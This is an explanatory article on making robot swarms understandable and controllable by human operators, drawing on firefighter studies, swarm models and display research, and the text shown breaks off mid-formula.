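# Making robot swarms understandable and controllable by people, with firefighting as the main case

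## What is a robot swarm, and why is it hard for a person to steer?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local rules and local communication. Each robot responds to what it can sense nearby, including its neighbours, and no central computer holds a plan for the whole group. The idea grew out of research on social insects and other animals that move or work in groups. IRIDIA, a robotics and artificial intelligence laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, lists mine clearance, search and rescue, surveillance and underwater exploration among the jobs that might suit swarms, and firefighting is a more recent candidate.

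A robot's controller is the program that turns what it senses into what it does. In a typical swarm, every robot runs the same controller. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that results from the robots' interactions and that neither an individual robot's program nor a central controller prescribes. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses this lack of prescription to distinguish emergent behaviour from collective behaviour in general. A person who wants to direct such a group therefore has no plan to read or edit.

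In an invented example, a walker reports smoke somewhere on a large moor. The fire service sends up twenty drones. Each carries a heat-sensing camera and a short-range radio, and all run the same controller. One operator watches them from a vehicle at the edge of the moor. The incident commander, the fire officer in charge of the whole response, is elsewhere and needs to know where the fire is and which way it is moving. Each drone keeps its distance from its neighbours, loosely follows them and turns towards heat, without a list of which drone searches where.

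### Swarms and fleets

A planning program could instead cut the moor into twenty strips and assign one to each drone. The drones would then be a fleet, meaning several robots that each have an explicit task or route from software or a person. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems, in which the software contains explicit goals and plans. Nobody has written down the group's behaviour in a swarm, and a single robot would probably achieve little on its own.

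Many systems called swarms are fleets. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) complain that "swarm" has become a buzzword for any system with several agents. One of their test cases is a light show in which hundreds of drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call the show a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists object because of how the drones produce the picture. The show fails two criteria on Vega and Nowzari's proposed checklist, because the drones do not act on what they sense and they follow outside control.

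Only four of the thirteen works on swarms tested against the checklist meet every condition, and the survey by Kolling and colleagues is not among them. The ban on leaders and external control, if read literally, would also exclude any swarm with an operator. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, notes that many researchers define swarms as having no central control, while others, with real tasks in mind, want to keep a human operator, which probably requires some centralisation. Steering a swarm only makes sense under the looser definition, where local rules coordinate the robots and a person may still intervene.

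Designers do without a plan partly to avoid a single point of failure. As IRIDIA explains, no robot in a swarm has a role that the others depend on. If three of the twenty drones come down in the smoke, the other seventeen keep searching under the same rules, whereas a fleet's planner has to detect the loss and reassign three strips. Swarms are also easy to enlarge. Each robot deals only with the neighbours in its range, so extra robots add no work for the others as long as the density stays roughly the same. Thirty drones over the same moor would be a denser swarm, which may behave differently. A swarm can also work where there is no communication network or positioning system.

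Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, point out that pure swarms give up the near-optimal plans of a central planner and the formal verification that industrial certification requires. They propose machines that run as a centrally planned system while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when they do not. The triggers they list for this switch include a broken radio link and the loss of the operator through fatigue or distraction. The design is sensible for keeping drones in the air but awkward for whoever supervises them, because the group would often turn into a swarm when the operator can see least of it.

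### The three-zone model

One of the better-known sets of local rules comes from biology. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated fish schools and bird flocks in which every member follows the same short routine. Around each member lie three zones, one outside the other: a small zone of repulsion, then a zone of orientation, then a zone of attraction. Ten times per simulated second, each member goes through these steps:

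1. It checks the zone of repulsion. If any neighbours are inside, it adds up the directions towards them, picks the opposite direction and skips step 2. Avoiding collisions comes before everything else.
2. Otherwise it adds up the headings of the neighbours in the zone of orientation (call the total *A*) and the directions towards the neighbours in the zone of attraction (call that *B*). With neighbours in only one zone, it uses that zone's total. With neighbours in both, it picks the direction ½(*A* + *B*). If it detects nobody, it keeps its course.
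3. A small random error shifts the chosen direction, because animals neither sense nor move exactly.
4. It turns towards that direction, by at most 4 degrees per step in the main simulations, and moves on at constant speed.

Each member has a blind cone behind it, where it cannot detect neighbours to align with or move towards. The routine does not refer to the group as a whole, its shape or its centre.

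Couzin and colleagues described the group's behaviour with two numbers between 0 and 1. Polarisation is the length of the average heading, *p* = |(1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ|, where *N* is the number of members and *v*ᵢ is the heading of member *i* as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 when all members move in the same direction and near 0 when their headings cancel out. The other number, angular momentum, is high when the members circle the group's centre in the same direction.

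They then changed only the widths of the two outer zones, in groups of a hundred. With almost no zone of orientation, the members form a loose cluster that stays together but has no consistent direction of travel (both numbers are low). A narrow zone of orientation inside a wide zone of attraction produces a ring, in which the members rotate around an empty middle. A wider zone of orientation produces a travelling group with high polarisation, whose members still change places. When the zone is wider still, the group moves straight in an almost fixed arrangement. If both zones are narrow, the group is more likely than not to break up. The changes between these states are sharp, so slightly changing every member's zone widths can switch the group from one behaviour to another.

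The same setting can also give different results. In a further experiment, Couzin and colleagues kept the outer edge of the zone of attraction at 14 units (the zone of repulsion has a radius of 1) and raised the orientation radius in small steps, running the group for 2,000 time steps at each value. The loose cluster turned into a ring as the radius approached 1.5 and into a travelling group beyond 2.5. When they lowered the radius again, no ring appeared. The group kept travelling until the radius fell below 1.5, where it collapsed into a loose cluster. At a radius of 2, identical members with identical rules can therefore either circle or travel, depending on what the group was doing before. No member stores that history, which is held in the members' positions and headings.

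Suppose the twenty drones on the moor follow three-zone rules and are circling a patch of warm ground. The operator widens the zone of orientation so that they fly to the site of a second smoke report, then restores the old setting when they arrive to make them circle again. If they behave like the simulated animals, they will keep flying in formation past the smoke. This would look like a fault to the operator, because the same setting made them circle ten minutes earlier. To get them circling again, the operator would probably have to narrow the zone until the group falls into a loose cluster, and then widen it again.

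It is unclear how much of this applies to real drones. The result comes from a simulation of animals, and Couzin and colleagues offered it as a prediction to test on fish. The ring also forms over a smaller range of settings in smaller groups, and it almost disappears when members can sense in every direction, as drones that exchange positions by radio can. I would not count on this particular ring appearing over a moor. The dependence on history looks more general. Couzin (2009) describes it as a principle of computer models of grouping that exactly the same individual rules can produce several stable group behaviours.

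### From rules to behaviour, and back

The routine above is short, but a reader cannot tell from it that a ring can form, let alone when. This gap between rules and group behaviour makes swarms hard to predict. Vega and Nowzari repeat a view from the literature on emergence that the only way to know what will happen is to "press play and find out", that is, to run a simulation. If the outcome depends on the swarm's history, the simulation must also start from the right state.

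An observer can know every robot's position at every moment and still not know what makes the group move as it does. Vega and Nowzari imagine six agents moving evenly around a circle. The six could be points on one rigid rotating object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate objects carried round by outside forces. They could also be robots with a one-bit sensor that turn one way at full rate if another robot is in view and the other way if not, which is enough to form a rotating circle under the right conditions. Or they could run a controller that someone designed to produce a circle around a chosen target. The tracks are identical in all four cases, but an operator who wants to intervene needs to know which one it is, because the groups would react differently. If one robot is stopped, robots on preset paths carry on as before, while a circle held together by mutual sensing may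 change or dissolve.

In the three-zone model, a sharp turn by one member of a travelling group also spreads to members far outside its range, because its neighbours align with it and their neighbours follow. The turn spreads much less well in a loose cluster. The effect of nudging one drone therefore depends on the state of the whole group, which the operator has to judge from outside.

The other gap runs from the desired group behaviour to the rules for individual robots. A fire service would want the group to cover the moor, find the fire and keep watching it, but the designer has to program individual drones. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) states that there is no general method for breaking a desired group behaviour down into individual rules, so designers copy biological examples or use trial and error. Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, in *Property-driven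 design for swarm robotics*, call the usual practice "code-and-fix". The designer writes a controller, tests the group, and changes the controller until the group does what it should, so the outcome depends on the designer's ingenuity.

In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) sort the difficulties into puzzles, problems and messes, three levels borrowed from the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff. Finding rules for one particular behaviour, such as gathering in one place, is a puzzle, and researchers have since solved many of these. Finding a general method that works across tasks is a problem. Automatic design addresses it by having an optimisation program search for controllers that score well on a stated task. Most of these methods still treat the swarm as a closed system, in which the uncertainty comes from the robots themselves. Getting a large swarm to work in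 the real world without further adjustment is a mess, because the design of the rules then also depends on people, animals, other machines, regulation and cost.

Burning moorland belongs in that last category. Automatic design does not remove the prediction gap either, because a search program can produce a controller that performs well in tests but that nobody can explain. Some researchers therefore build controllers that people can read.

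### Why keep an operator

If a swarm is so hard to steer, one could leave it alone. Kolling and colleagues expect swarms to run by themselves most of the time, and give three reasons for having an operator all the same. An operator can notice and correct the shortcomings of the autonomy: the drones on the moor might gather over a sun-heated barn roof, because their controller turns them towards heat and a roof is hot. An operator can also supply information that the robots have no means of sensing, such as a forecast that the wind will shift within the hour. And goals change. Once the fire's position is known, the incident commander may care less about the moor than about the road by which campers are leaving, and someone has to convey that to the drones. (There are several kinds of command for doing so, and changing a zone radius is only one of them.)

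Barca keeps these reasons and adds that an operator can take responsibility for decisions when a swarm undertakes high-risk tasks. Better software could reduce the need for an operator to correct mistakes, but someone would still have to answer for a decision that puts people at risk, even if the swarm never made an error. Barca also does not expect fully autonomous swarms in unstructured, changing environments soon. The responsibility argument seems stronger than this forecast, which relies on a 2015 survey by Kolling and colleagues, because eleven years is a long time in this field.

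Operators can be more or less closely involved. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it takes certain kinds of action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Barca defines the terms slightly differently. In that version, a person on the loop supervises, while a person in the loop takes an active part in low-level decisions. The first definition is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the system goes ahead when the operator does nothing.

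One mission can combine the two, and operators may have to switch between them. The twenty drones might search the moor with the operator on the loop, but each need approval before following a heat source across the boundary towards a village. If the operator turns away for two minutes to answer the radio, the search continues, but any drone that has reached the boundary circles there until it gets approval, whether the heat on the other side comes from a garden bonfire or the fire itself.

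## What do firefighters want from a swarm, and what do they keep for themselves?

The person who approves a drone's flight across that boundary is part of a chain of command that predates drones. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) describe this chain in Swiss volunteer brigades in *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*. One or two commanders oversee the incident and decide where people and equipment go. They start planning when the call comes in, using the first reports about terrain, water and the size of the fire, and correct the plan on arrival. Crews then rescue people and put out the fire, and afterwards they look for embers and document the site. Throughout, crews filter what they learn from victims, bystanders and medical staff and report it to the commander, who forms the overall picture.

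Where there is a drone team, it works under the commander's authority and flies when the commander asks. It is not a permanent part of the unit at the scene. A swarm would have to fit into this arrangement, and several groups of researchers have asked firefighters how it could.

### The Bristol study

For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues talked to 37 people: 23 from three fire and rescue services (two in the UK and one in Spain), eight who dealt with stored goods in places ranging from a food bank to the space industry, and six who worked in bridge inspection. Mutual shaping is a method in which developers and future users influence each other from early on, as the users learn what the technology could do and the developers learn what the work is like.

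The firefighters met in focus groups of six, four and thirteen. They first described their work, their tools and their attitude to robots. The researchers then explained swarm robotics and presented four imaginary scenarios. In the first, a swarm collected information inside a burning building. In the second, it showed people the way out or relayed communications. In the other two, swarms put out fires, one in a building and one in a forest. A discussion followed. Participants filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end of the session.

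The firefighters said they deal with fires quickly once they find them. They have difficulty finding the fire and the people in it because the first reports are often wrong. A reported hedge fire can turn out to be a burning building, and there can be casualties at a site where nobody was reported trapped.

After the session, 20 of the 23 participants rated robots as very or extremely useful for firefighting and rescue. Twenty-two were very or extremely likely to accept help from robots, up from 18 beforehand. Opinion moved further on the number of robots, with those wanting "many" rising from three to ten and those wanting "a few" falling from thirteen to nine. At the end, one person wanted a single robot, two left the question blank, and one ticked two answers. Participants liked the redundancy of a swarm and how quickly it could search. Small robots could go through several rooms at once,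 and the crew would know from a beep which room to enter first.

More than half of the participants ticked each of four information tasks: locating victims, assessing the incident, mapping the surroundings and providing communication links. Far fewer than half ticked clearing the way, rescuing victims or extinguishing the fire. Extinguishing was also the only task that lost votes during the session, although two of the four scenarios had shown a swarm doing it. The participants thought extinguishing a fire was too complex for robots.

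The firefighters were open to some physical actions, though. In the discussions, they suggested that drones could blow smoke out of a building with their propellers or attack a fire on floors that ladders cannot reach. They also wanted robots to light the exit route, because heat stress can leave a firefighter confused and lost inside a building.

The firefighters would not hand over the decision to the robots. Their example was a robot that opens a window, which lets in oxygen and changes how the fire behaves. Blowing smoke out with propellers also changes the air flow, so their objection seems to be about who decides when to act. One participant also considered the press coverage. Robots might save people a thousand times, but after a single failure in which a building or a life was lost, newspapers would write about firefighters who sat outside while the robots got it wrong.

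Fifteen participants chose "semi-autonomous" as the best mode of operation, and few still wanted fully controlled robots by the end. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues interpret this as a preference for a human in the loop, but the questionnaire is not precise enough to show that. "Semi-autonomous" was the option between "fully controlled" and "fully autonomous", so a firefighter who chose it might want the drones to wait for approval at each boundary, or might be content to watch and step in when needed.

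Most of the firefighters' conditions for trusting the robots were practical. Crews have little time for checks, so the robots must be quick to set up and easy to maintain. Training must be cheap, and the robots must not get in the way of firefighters or casualties. Their reports should be short and already processed, because crews have plenty of other information to deal with, and accurate, because people will act on them. One participant warned that the first failure would destroy the case for using robots. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues concede that reliability is hard to guarantee for a swarm, because designers struggle to predict what behaviour will emerge and find it even harder to rule out any other behaviour.

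For accountability, participants asked for all data to be stored with timestamps so that the service could use it in internal investigations. If the log held only positions, an investigator would still have to work out why the robots moved as they did. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues go further and say that people should be able to query the swarm and get an answer they can understand.

People in the other two sectors also wanted to keep some of the work for themselves. Staff at a charity shop would let a swarm sort donations but wanted to set the prices themselves. Bridge inspectors wanted robots to survey hard-to-reach places, but they judge a defect partly by touch and by tapping the structure with a hammer. One feared that inspectors who stopped doing the hands-on work would lose the skill of spotting defects in pictures. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues call the part people want to keep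 "the art of the profession".

The only outright refusal came from a large retailer that already ran a centralised robotic warehouse. Its representative disliked that the company would lack constant central control over individual robots and might not know where the swarm's information and behaviour came from. The firefighters were less blunt, but an incident commander could raise the same objections.

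### What a few dozen people can tell a designer

Focus groups are good for finding requirements. If one firefighter points out that an open window feeds a fire, the point holds however many colleagues agree. The questionnaire counts are much weaker evidence. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues recruited by email, word of mouth and visits to fire services, and they state that the study is not a quantitative analysis of users' needs. Both British groups met at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and all three groups filled in the second questionnaire right after a presentation and discussion led by people who work on swarms. Politeness might explain some of the change in their answers. The rise from three votes to ten for "many" robots probably means that firefighters can see the point of a swarm once someone explains it. We can't tell from the votes whether they would still want one after maintaining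 it for a month.

Participants in 2020 trusted robots least with extinguishing fires, but in later interviews this task was part of the main proposal. *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024) analysed 18.5 hours of conversation with 15 firefighters from around the world about drones that can carry heavy loads. The most prominent use was a swarm that patrols high-risk areas for long periods and directly attacks wildfires in the first minutes after they break out.

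The two results may be compatible. Many of the worries in 2020 were about buildings with people inside, whereas a three-minute-old wildfire may have no crew nearby. The questions also differed, and asking about aircraft with a large payload will prompt more talk of dropping water than asking about robots in general. The samples, of 23 and 15, are too small to tell how much of the difference comes from the type of fire, the wording or the people interviewed.

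The interviews are still useful, because the alternative is to build a swarm first and then look for people who need it. In *ULTRA-SWARM*, Tzoumas describes spending a year talking with firefighters before designing any swarm algorithms for them.

### Who directs the swarm, and at what level?

*Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, a 2020 Swedish case study by Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, examined how firefighters might give orders to a swarm in a forest fire. The researchers held two workshops with three unit commanders and five firefighters trained to fly drones, drawn from two fire departments. Participants used printed maps, pens and small plastic cubes to show how they currently fight a forest fire with one drone. They then fought the same fire with an imaginary swarm, in which different drones carried cameras, heat sensors, searchlights or other equipment.

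With a single drone, the operator first finds out where the fire is and how large it is, then looks for access roads, water and natural barriers such as rivers. The operator and the commander assess how the fire will spread, and the commander makes the plan. While the crews fight the fire, the operator stays close to the commander so that the two can talk. Unless someone needs a continuous picture, the operator saves energy by landing the drone between updates, which are made every 10 to 15 minutes.

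The imaginary swarm did much more. In dry seasons it formed a line several kilometres long and swept high-risk land. A drone that spotted a possible fire called in others to check, while the rest closed the gap in the line. Once crews arrived, some drones watched over them and lit their work at night. Large helicopter drones fetched water from lakes and either dropped it along a line the operator had drawn on a tablet or found the fires in a designated area themselves. The participants sent these water drones to the downwind front, where the fire was fiercest, and left the less intense rear to the crews on the ground.

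Some of what firefighters want is a fleet rather than a swarm. Robots following local rules could form a search line that closes its own gaps, but dropping water along a line drawn by the operator is an explicitly assigned task.

From the workshops Bjurling and colleagues derived a model with four levels at which the operator works:

1. At the level of the whole swarm, the operator sends it to an area, sets its overall mission and monitors its general state.
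2. At the level of a subswarm, the operator deals with part of the group, for instance by telling the drones with lamps to light the crews' way while the others carry on.
3. At the level of a single drone, the operator gives it a special job or flies it by hand.
4. At the level of the payload, the operator switches from an ordinary camera to a heat camera, say, or picks the exact spot where water should fall.

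The operator moves back and forth between the first three and uses the fourth all the time, because nearly everything the operator knows comes through the drones' sensors. Bjurling and colleagues point out that experiments on human–swarm interaction mostly cover the first two levels and seldom the third. Such experiments leave out the strain on the moor operator who takes over one drone to look for campers behind a ridge and still has to know roughly what the other nineteen are doing as they keep moving.

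The commander has a smaller place in the model and deals with the operator and the swarm as one joint system. Bjurling and colleagues label this link Level 0 and set it aside as peripheral to their study, but it matters a great deal to a fire service. The incident commander may want the road watched, and somebody has to decide whether to move the whole swarm, split it or send one drone. The workshops suggest that the operator would decide, but nobody tested this arrangement under pressure. The model also leaves out what prompts an operator to change levels.

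Both workshops produced very similar scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring, although only two people attended the first. A deeper difficulty is what Bjurling and colleagues call the envisioned world problem. A new technology changes the work it was designed for, so people can be confident but wrong about how they would use it. The eight participants knew forest fires and single drones well, but none could have known what it is like to supervise a swarm in a fire, since Bjurling and colleagues were aware of no drone swarm in active operation anywhere at the time.

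### A firefighter inside the swarm

Unlike the Swedish operator, who has a clear view of a screen, a firefighter searching a burning warehouse can see almost nothing. Protective clothing dulls the sense of touch, and the noise of the breathing apparatus makes it hard to hear. The GUARDIANS project, which began in about 2007, developed ground robots to accompany firefighters into such places and guide them through the smoke. *Human Swarm Interactions Requirements* (Gancet, 2010) summarizes what the engineers learned from working with firefighters, particularly the SyFire brigade.

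The engineers treated the firefighter as an exceptional member of the swarm. The robots surround and move with the firefighter, who has more autonomy, skill and authority than they do. The swarm works out a direction to follow from the positions of the firefighter, the obstacles and the destination. The firefighter sees this direction on an array of small lights on the helmet, because lights on the robots would be invisible in thick smoke. The engineers planned to signal nearby hazards through a tactile device in the firefighter's gear and, optionally, sirens on the robots.

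The engineers built two versions of the light array. One pointed in the direction to go, and the other displayed coded commands that the wearer had to interpret. Firefighters strongly preferred simple, unambiguous direction indicators. Gancet gives no numbers for this preference, but it is plausible for someone crawling through smoke.

Firefighters would send just as few signals to the robots. The robots would track the firefighter's movements with ultrasonic and infrared sensors and adapt their own, so walking would serve as input. The only deliberate input on the mandatory list was a set of buttons on the gear, for example to make the swarm lead the team to the exit in an emergency. Gancet advised against gestures because the robots' cameras could not detect them in smoke. Voice recognition was optional and was suggested for detecting calls for help from other people in the building.

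GUARDIANS divided the work at the base station outside among three roles. Robot operators controlled the robots, sensor data specialists interpreted readings such as temperature and chemical concentrations, and a coordinator ran the mission. Gancet strongly recommends separating robot operation from sensor reading, and reports that it lowered the mental load on everyone at the station. The operator's display had a main view in two or three dimensions, an overview map and a log of events. Firefighters who tried the display considered the log a major part of it and wanted every entry to show the time.

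The needs of firefighters and operators differ most clearly when robots break down. The firefighter should not have to think about it. Guidance should get worse only gradually as the swarm shrinks, and ideally two or three remaining robots could still lead a person out. The operator at the base station must be able to tell which robots are connected and what kind of data they are sending. An alert that a robot has failed is essential to the operator but would distract a firefighter in smoke, so a single display for both would serve at least one of them badly.

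Unlike an operator, a firefighter also shares a floor with the robots. Gancet requires that the robots have no sharp edges and cannot produce sparks when they collide. The robots on a given area of floor must not together weigh more than a firefighter, in case the fire has weakened the floor.

The requirements put the firefighter's authority above the swarm's, but they also allow for times when people at the base station control the swarm directly and the firefighters inside can only watch. They contain no rule for whose instruction prevails if an operator and a firefighter need different things from the swarm, for example if the operator sends the robots to check a chemical store while the firefighter is following the robots' directions to the exit.

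### Exercises with drones, and the wish for a pilot

GUARDIANS showed firefighters prototypes, but most of the people in the Bristol and Swedish studies had to imagine the robots. Li and colleagues went further in autumn 2022 by adding two drones to the regular exercises of two Swiss volunteer brigades, one with a simulated building fire and the other with a forest fire. The larger drone provided a view from above, a loudspeaker for addressing people and a spotlight for pointing things out. The smaller one searched for victims. A drone officer next to the commander watched the video on a tablet and passed on the important information.

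Li and colleagues used only two drones, which is too few to be a swarm. Hidden pilots flew them while the participants believed the drones were acting by themselves, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. The opinions collected therefore concern drones guided by human judgement. An autonomous drone might make mistakes that no pilot would, and the firefighters had no chance to see such mistakes.

Sixty-seven firefighters took part, including the commanders and drone officers, and Li and colleagues interviewed 25 of them. The firefighters liked the spotlight because it stayed over a victim until the rescuers arrived, so nobody had to take in the message the moment it came. Spoken announcements helped to move bystanders away but were less clear. One bystander said two groups stood along the same fence and neither was sure which one the drone was addressing.

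The commander of the building exercise worried about too much information. He or she suggested adding a person to handle the drones' video and messages, or sending information directly to the crews through helmets that display thermal images and other data. The helmets would reduce the commander's load but add to that of the crews, and firefighters in the GUARDIANS tests wanted little more than a pointer. Firefighters have similar complaints about the equipment they already carry. In interviews about communication technology in general by NIST, the US standards institute, one firefighter asked designers to "make sure what we have actually works better" before adding anything new.

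Many participants again favoured a middle level of autonomy, in which the drones present options and a person decides. One exercise commander imagined a drone loaded with the brigade's prepared plans for a forest fire, including the water points, that suggests a good location for the commander to confirm. Higher-ranking firefighters tended to be more open to machine decisions, because a machine can weigh many factors quickly and might make fewer errors. That pattern is based on a handful of senior people, only one of whom had been in overall command during an exercise.

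A firefighter in the forest exercise saw a risk in relying on the drones at all, because if a drone searched an area and found nobody, people would say it was fine and might not check it themselves. The same habit could weaken the exercise commander's proposal, since a person who routinely confirms every suggestion no longer decides very much. The commander of the building exercise would not take a drone on a real mission without first practising with it ten times.

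Firefighters in Thailand put more emphasis on having a person to talk to. For *Firefighting with Drone Assistance*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 firefighting professionals there about their experience with drones and what they would want from them. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a position paper that draws on these interviews, reports that firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to relying only on an autonomous drone. A coordinator explained that automatic alerts can be ambiguous, so the team asks the pilot to check an alert before acting on it. During field trials, another firefighter told the researchers, "I'd rather get a direct call from a human operator".

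Boonyard and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 held this view, and the interviews were about drones in general. The preference still fits the Swiss results, since both groups wanted someone who knows firefighting and can turn a machine's reports into something a crew can use.

With a swarm, this job would fall to the operator, and it would be harder. A pilot who flies one drone knows why it turned, but a swarm's operator may see the swarm turn without knowing why. A crew that called to ask would still reach a person, but the operator could explain the swarm's behavior only as well as they understood it.

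A brigade also needs someone available to work with the drones. From interviews and focus groups, Schmidt and Zweiger (2026), in *Adoption and Use of Drones*, find that technology matters less to the use of drones in fire brigades than alarm procedures, law, staffing, training and trust between people. These are early results, published while the study was still collecting data. Professional brigades benefit from stable staffing, while volunteer brigades depend more on flexible coordination and regular training. In the Swiss exercises, the drones were in the air a minute after the alarm, and the volunteers took another 15 to 20 minutes to reach the scene. A volunteer brigade that wants a pilot to interpret the first pictures would need someone on duty who isn't travelling to the fire at the time.

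## How can an operator see what a swarm is doing?

To answer a crew's questions, an operator needs a good picture of what the swarm is doing. Researchers call the quality of this picture situation awareness. Many follow the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On the moor, an operator might see twelve of the twenty drones over the northern slope, realise that they have turned towards heat there, and expect the southern slope to have no drones in five minutes.

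### Why not show every drone?

The simplest display is a map with a moving dot for each robot. Twenty dots are probably manageable. With hundreds, the radio link may not carry enough data to keep the dots current, and people struggle to follow them anyway.

To draw 256 simulated robots, one display in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) needed two coordinates and a heading from each robot, or 768 numbers, 60 times a second. A summary made up of a centre and two ellipses needed 34 numbers, and would still need 34 for a thousand robots.

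Showing operators less data can also make a swarm easier to control. Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics*, ran an online game in which thousands of people steered simulated particles. In one version, players used 100 particles to push a block to a goal, with one of four displays: every particle, an outline around the outermost particles, the average position alone, or the average position with an ellipse for the spread. Players who saw only the average finished fastest, followed by those with the ellipse, those who saw every particle and, last, those with the outline. Shahrokhi and colleagues had expected players to get slower as the display showed less. Test players found it overwhelming to track 100 particles, and they called the outline confusing and irritating because a single particle stuck behind an obstacle stretched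 it across the screen.

An earlier report on the same game, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), found that the ellipse worked better than the average alone, so the order of those two is uncertain. In both reports, either summary worked better than the full display. However, the particles all received the same command and moved the same way, unlike robots in an autonomous swarm, so the average gave players most of the information they needed. Players could also lose a few particles and still win, whereas a fire service would want to know if three drones were missing.

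People seem to recognise this trade-off. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, one with dots and one with a heat map, which colours each area by how many drones are there. Of the 100, 79 preferred the heat map for larger swarms and 72 preferred it when time was short, but 74 preferred the dots for spotting errors in the swarm. The heat map also got higher usability ratings. The participants only gave opinions on videos and didn't have to find a fire or a faulty drone, but their answers suggest using the heat map as the main view and keeping the dots available for checking.

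### What a centre and a spread leave out

Suppose the moor is 2 km wide and the display shows only the mean position of the twenty drones and their spread. To keep the sum short, consider only how far each drone is from the western edge. Ten drones fly in a north–south line at 400 m and the other ten in a second line at 1,600 m. Their mean position is

x̄ = (10 × 400 + 10 × 1,600) / 20 = 1,000 m.

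The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, σ² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)². Every drone is 600 m from the mean, so the variance is 360,000 m² and the standard deviation, its square root, is 600 m. The display puts a cross in the middle of the moor with a spread of 600 m on either side.

If the drones are instead spaced evenly across the moor, 104 m apart, with the first and last 12 m from the edges, the mean is again 1,000 m and the standard deviation is again 600 m, to within a metre. The display looks the same, although in the split swarm the cross marks a place where there are no drones. A fire along the middle of the moor is at most 52 m east or west of the nearest drone in the even arrangement, but 600 m in the split one.

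An operator who sees the swarm's spread grow cannot tell whether the whole group is loosening or one drone is lost. If nineteen drones hover together in the middle and one drifts to the eastern edge, the mean position moves by only 50 m, but the standard deviation jumps from almost nothing to 218 m.

Walker's summary display reduces the problem by drawing one ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller one around its middle half. The inner ellipse would be roughly half as wide as the outer one for the evenly spaced drones, but about equally wide for the split swarm. This similarity in width suggests that the middle is empty, but an operator would have to know to look for it. A heat map of the split swarm would show two bright bands with a dark gap between them.

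If the radios reach 500 m, a display that draws the radio links between drones would show no line across the gap between the two halves. The operator would then know that the halves have stopped coordinating, which positions alone cannot show. However, links soon clutter the screen. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (2020) describes a tool that displays what each of ten robots takes to be true, and its developers doubt that it would stay readable with hundreds. They suggest bundling neighbouring lines to make dense networks easier to read.

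No single summary of a swarm suits every task. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020), Roundtree, Cody and colleagues review earlier comparisons of abstract displays with displays of individual robots and find conflicting results. Abstract displays did worse when operators had to send a swarm to one place and keep it out of another. They did as well or better when people had to recognise the structure of an animal group or when the data link varied in quality. An operator steering a swarm around power lines may need to see its edges, but one checking only whether there are drones over the northern slope does not.

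### Late and missing reports

The calculations above assume that the computer has every drone's position. On a real moor, it would have to estimate these positions from the reports it receives, and with short-range radios, a report from the far side would have to pass from drone to drone. *Omnipotent Virtual Giant for Remote Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), which presents a virtual-reality interface, warns that limited communication will delay the operator's view of the swarm. Robots near the operator may therefore have to choose which information to pass on first.

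A drone that flies at up to 10 metres per second and last reported 30 seconds ago may now be anywhere within 300 metres of its reported position. Showing it as an ordinary dot makes its position look more certain than it is. The display could instead draw a circle that grows with time, fade the dot, or print the age of the report beside it. Summaries can mislead in the same way. If the computer averages positions that are one second old with others that are a minute old, it may place the swarm's centre somewhere it never was.

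When communication is delayed, a display can also estimate where the robots are now. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) found that delay made it harder for operators to guide a swarm to targets, and that a predictive display helped remove this effect. According to Roundtree and colleagues, the display showed each robot's expected position 20 seconds ahead, and operators who had it performed as well with a delay as others did without a delay.

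The prediction assumes that the robots keep following their rules. If a drone has come down in the smoke, its dot may keep moving across the screen until somebody notices that its reports have stopped. Predicted positions should therefore look different from reported ones. In *One Future, Every Robot* (2026), each robot tries to predict the future state of the whole group from its own observations and its neighbours' messages. The paper does not study operators, but an operator in contact with only one or two drones could in principle receive such a forecast from them.

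### The belief map and the confidence map

Divband Soorati and colleagues designed an interface for disaster response in which the operator's picture comes entirely from such local contacts. It divides the area into a grid of 40 by 40 cells. Every drone carries two maps of this grid, and so does the operator. The belief map records where the drone thinks there is a disaster, such as a fire. The confidence map records how certain it is about each cell. The maps change in four ways:

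1. A drone sets its confidence to 1 in every cell within two cells of its position. If it sees the disaster in any of them, it sets its belief there to 1.
2. When two drones come within four cells of each other, they exchange maps and combine them cell by cell. The operator's map does the same with drones that fly near the operator.
3. Confidence fades slightly with time, because what a drone saw earlier may no longer be true.
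4. Each drone moves towards cells where its confidence is low, which sends it to places that it and its neighbours have not visited recently.

For the belief *b* about a cell, drone *i* combines its value with that of drone *j* by the rule

*b*ᵢ ← [φρᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − φ)ρⱼ*b*ⱼ] / (ρᵢ + ρⱼ),

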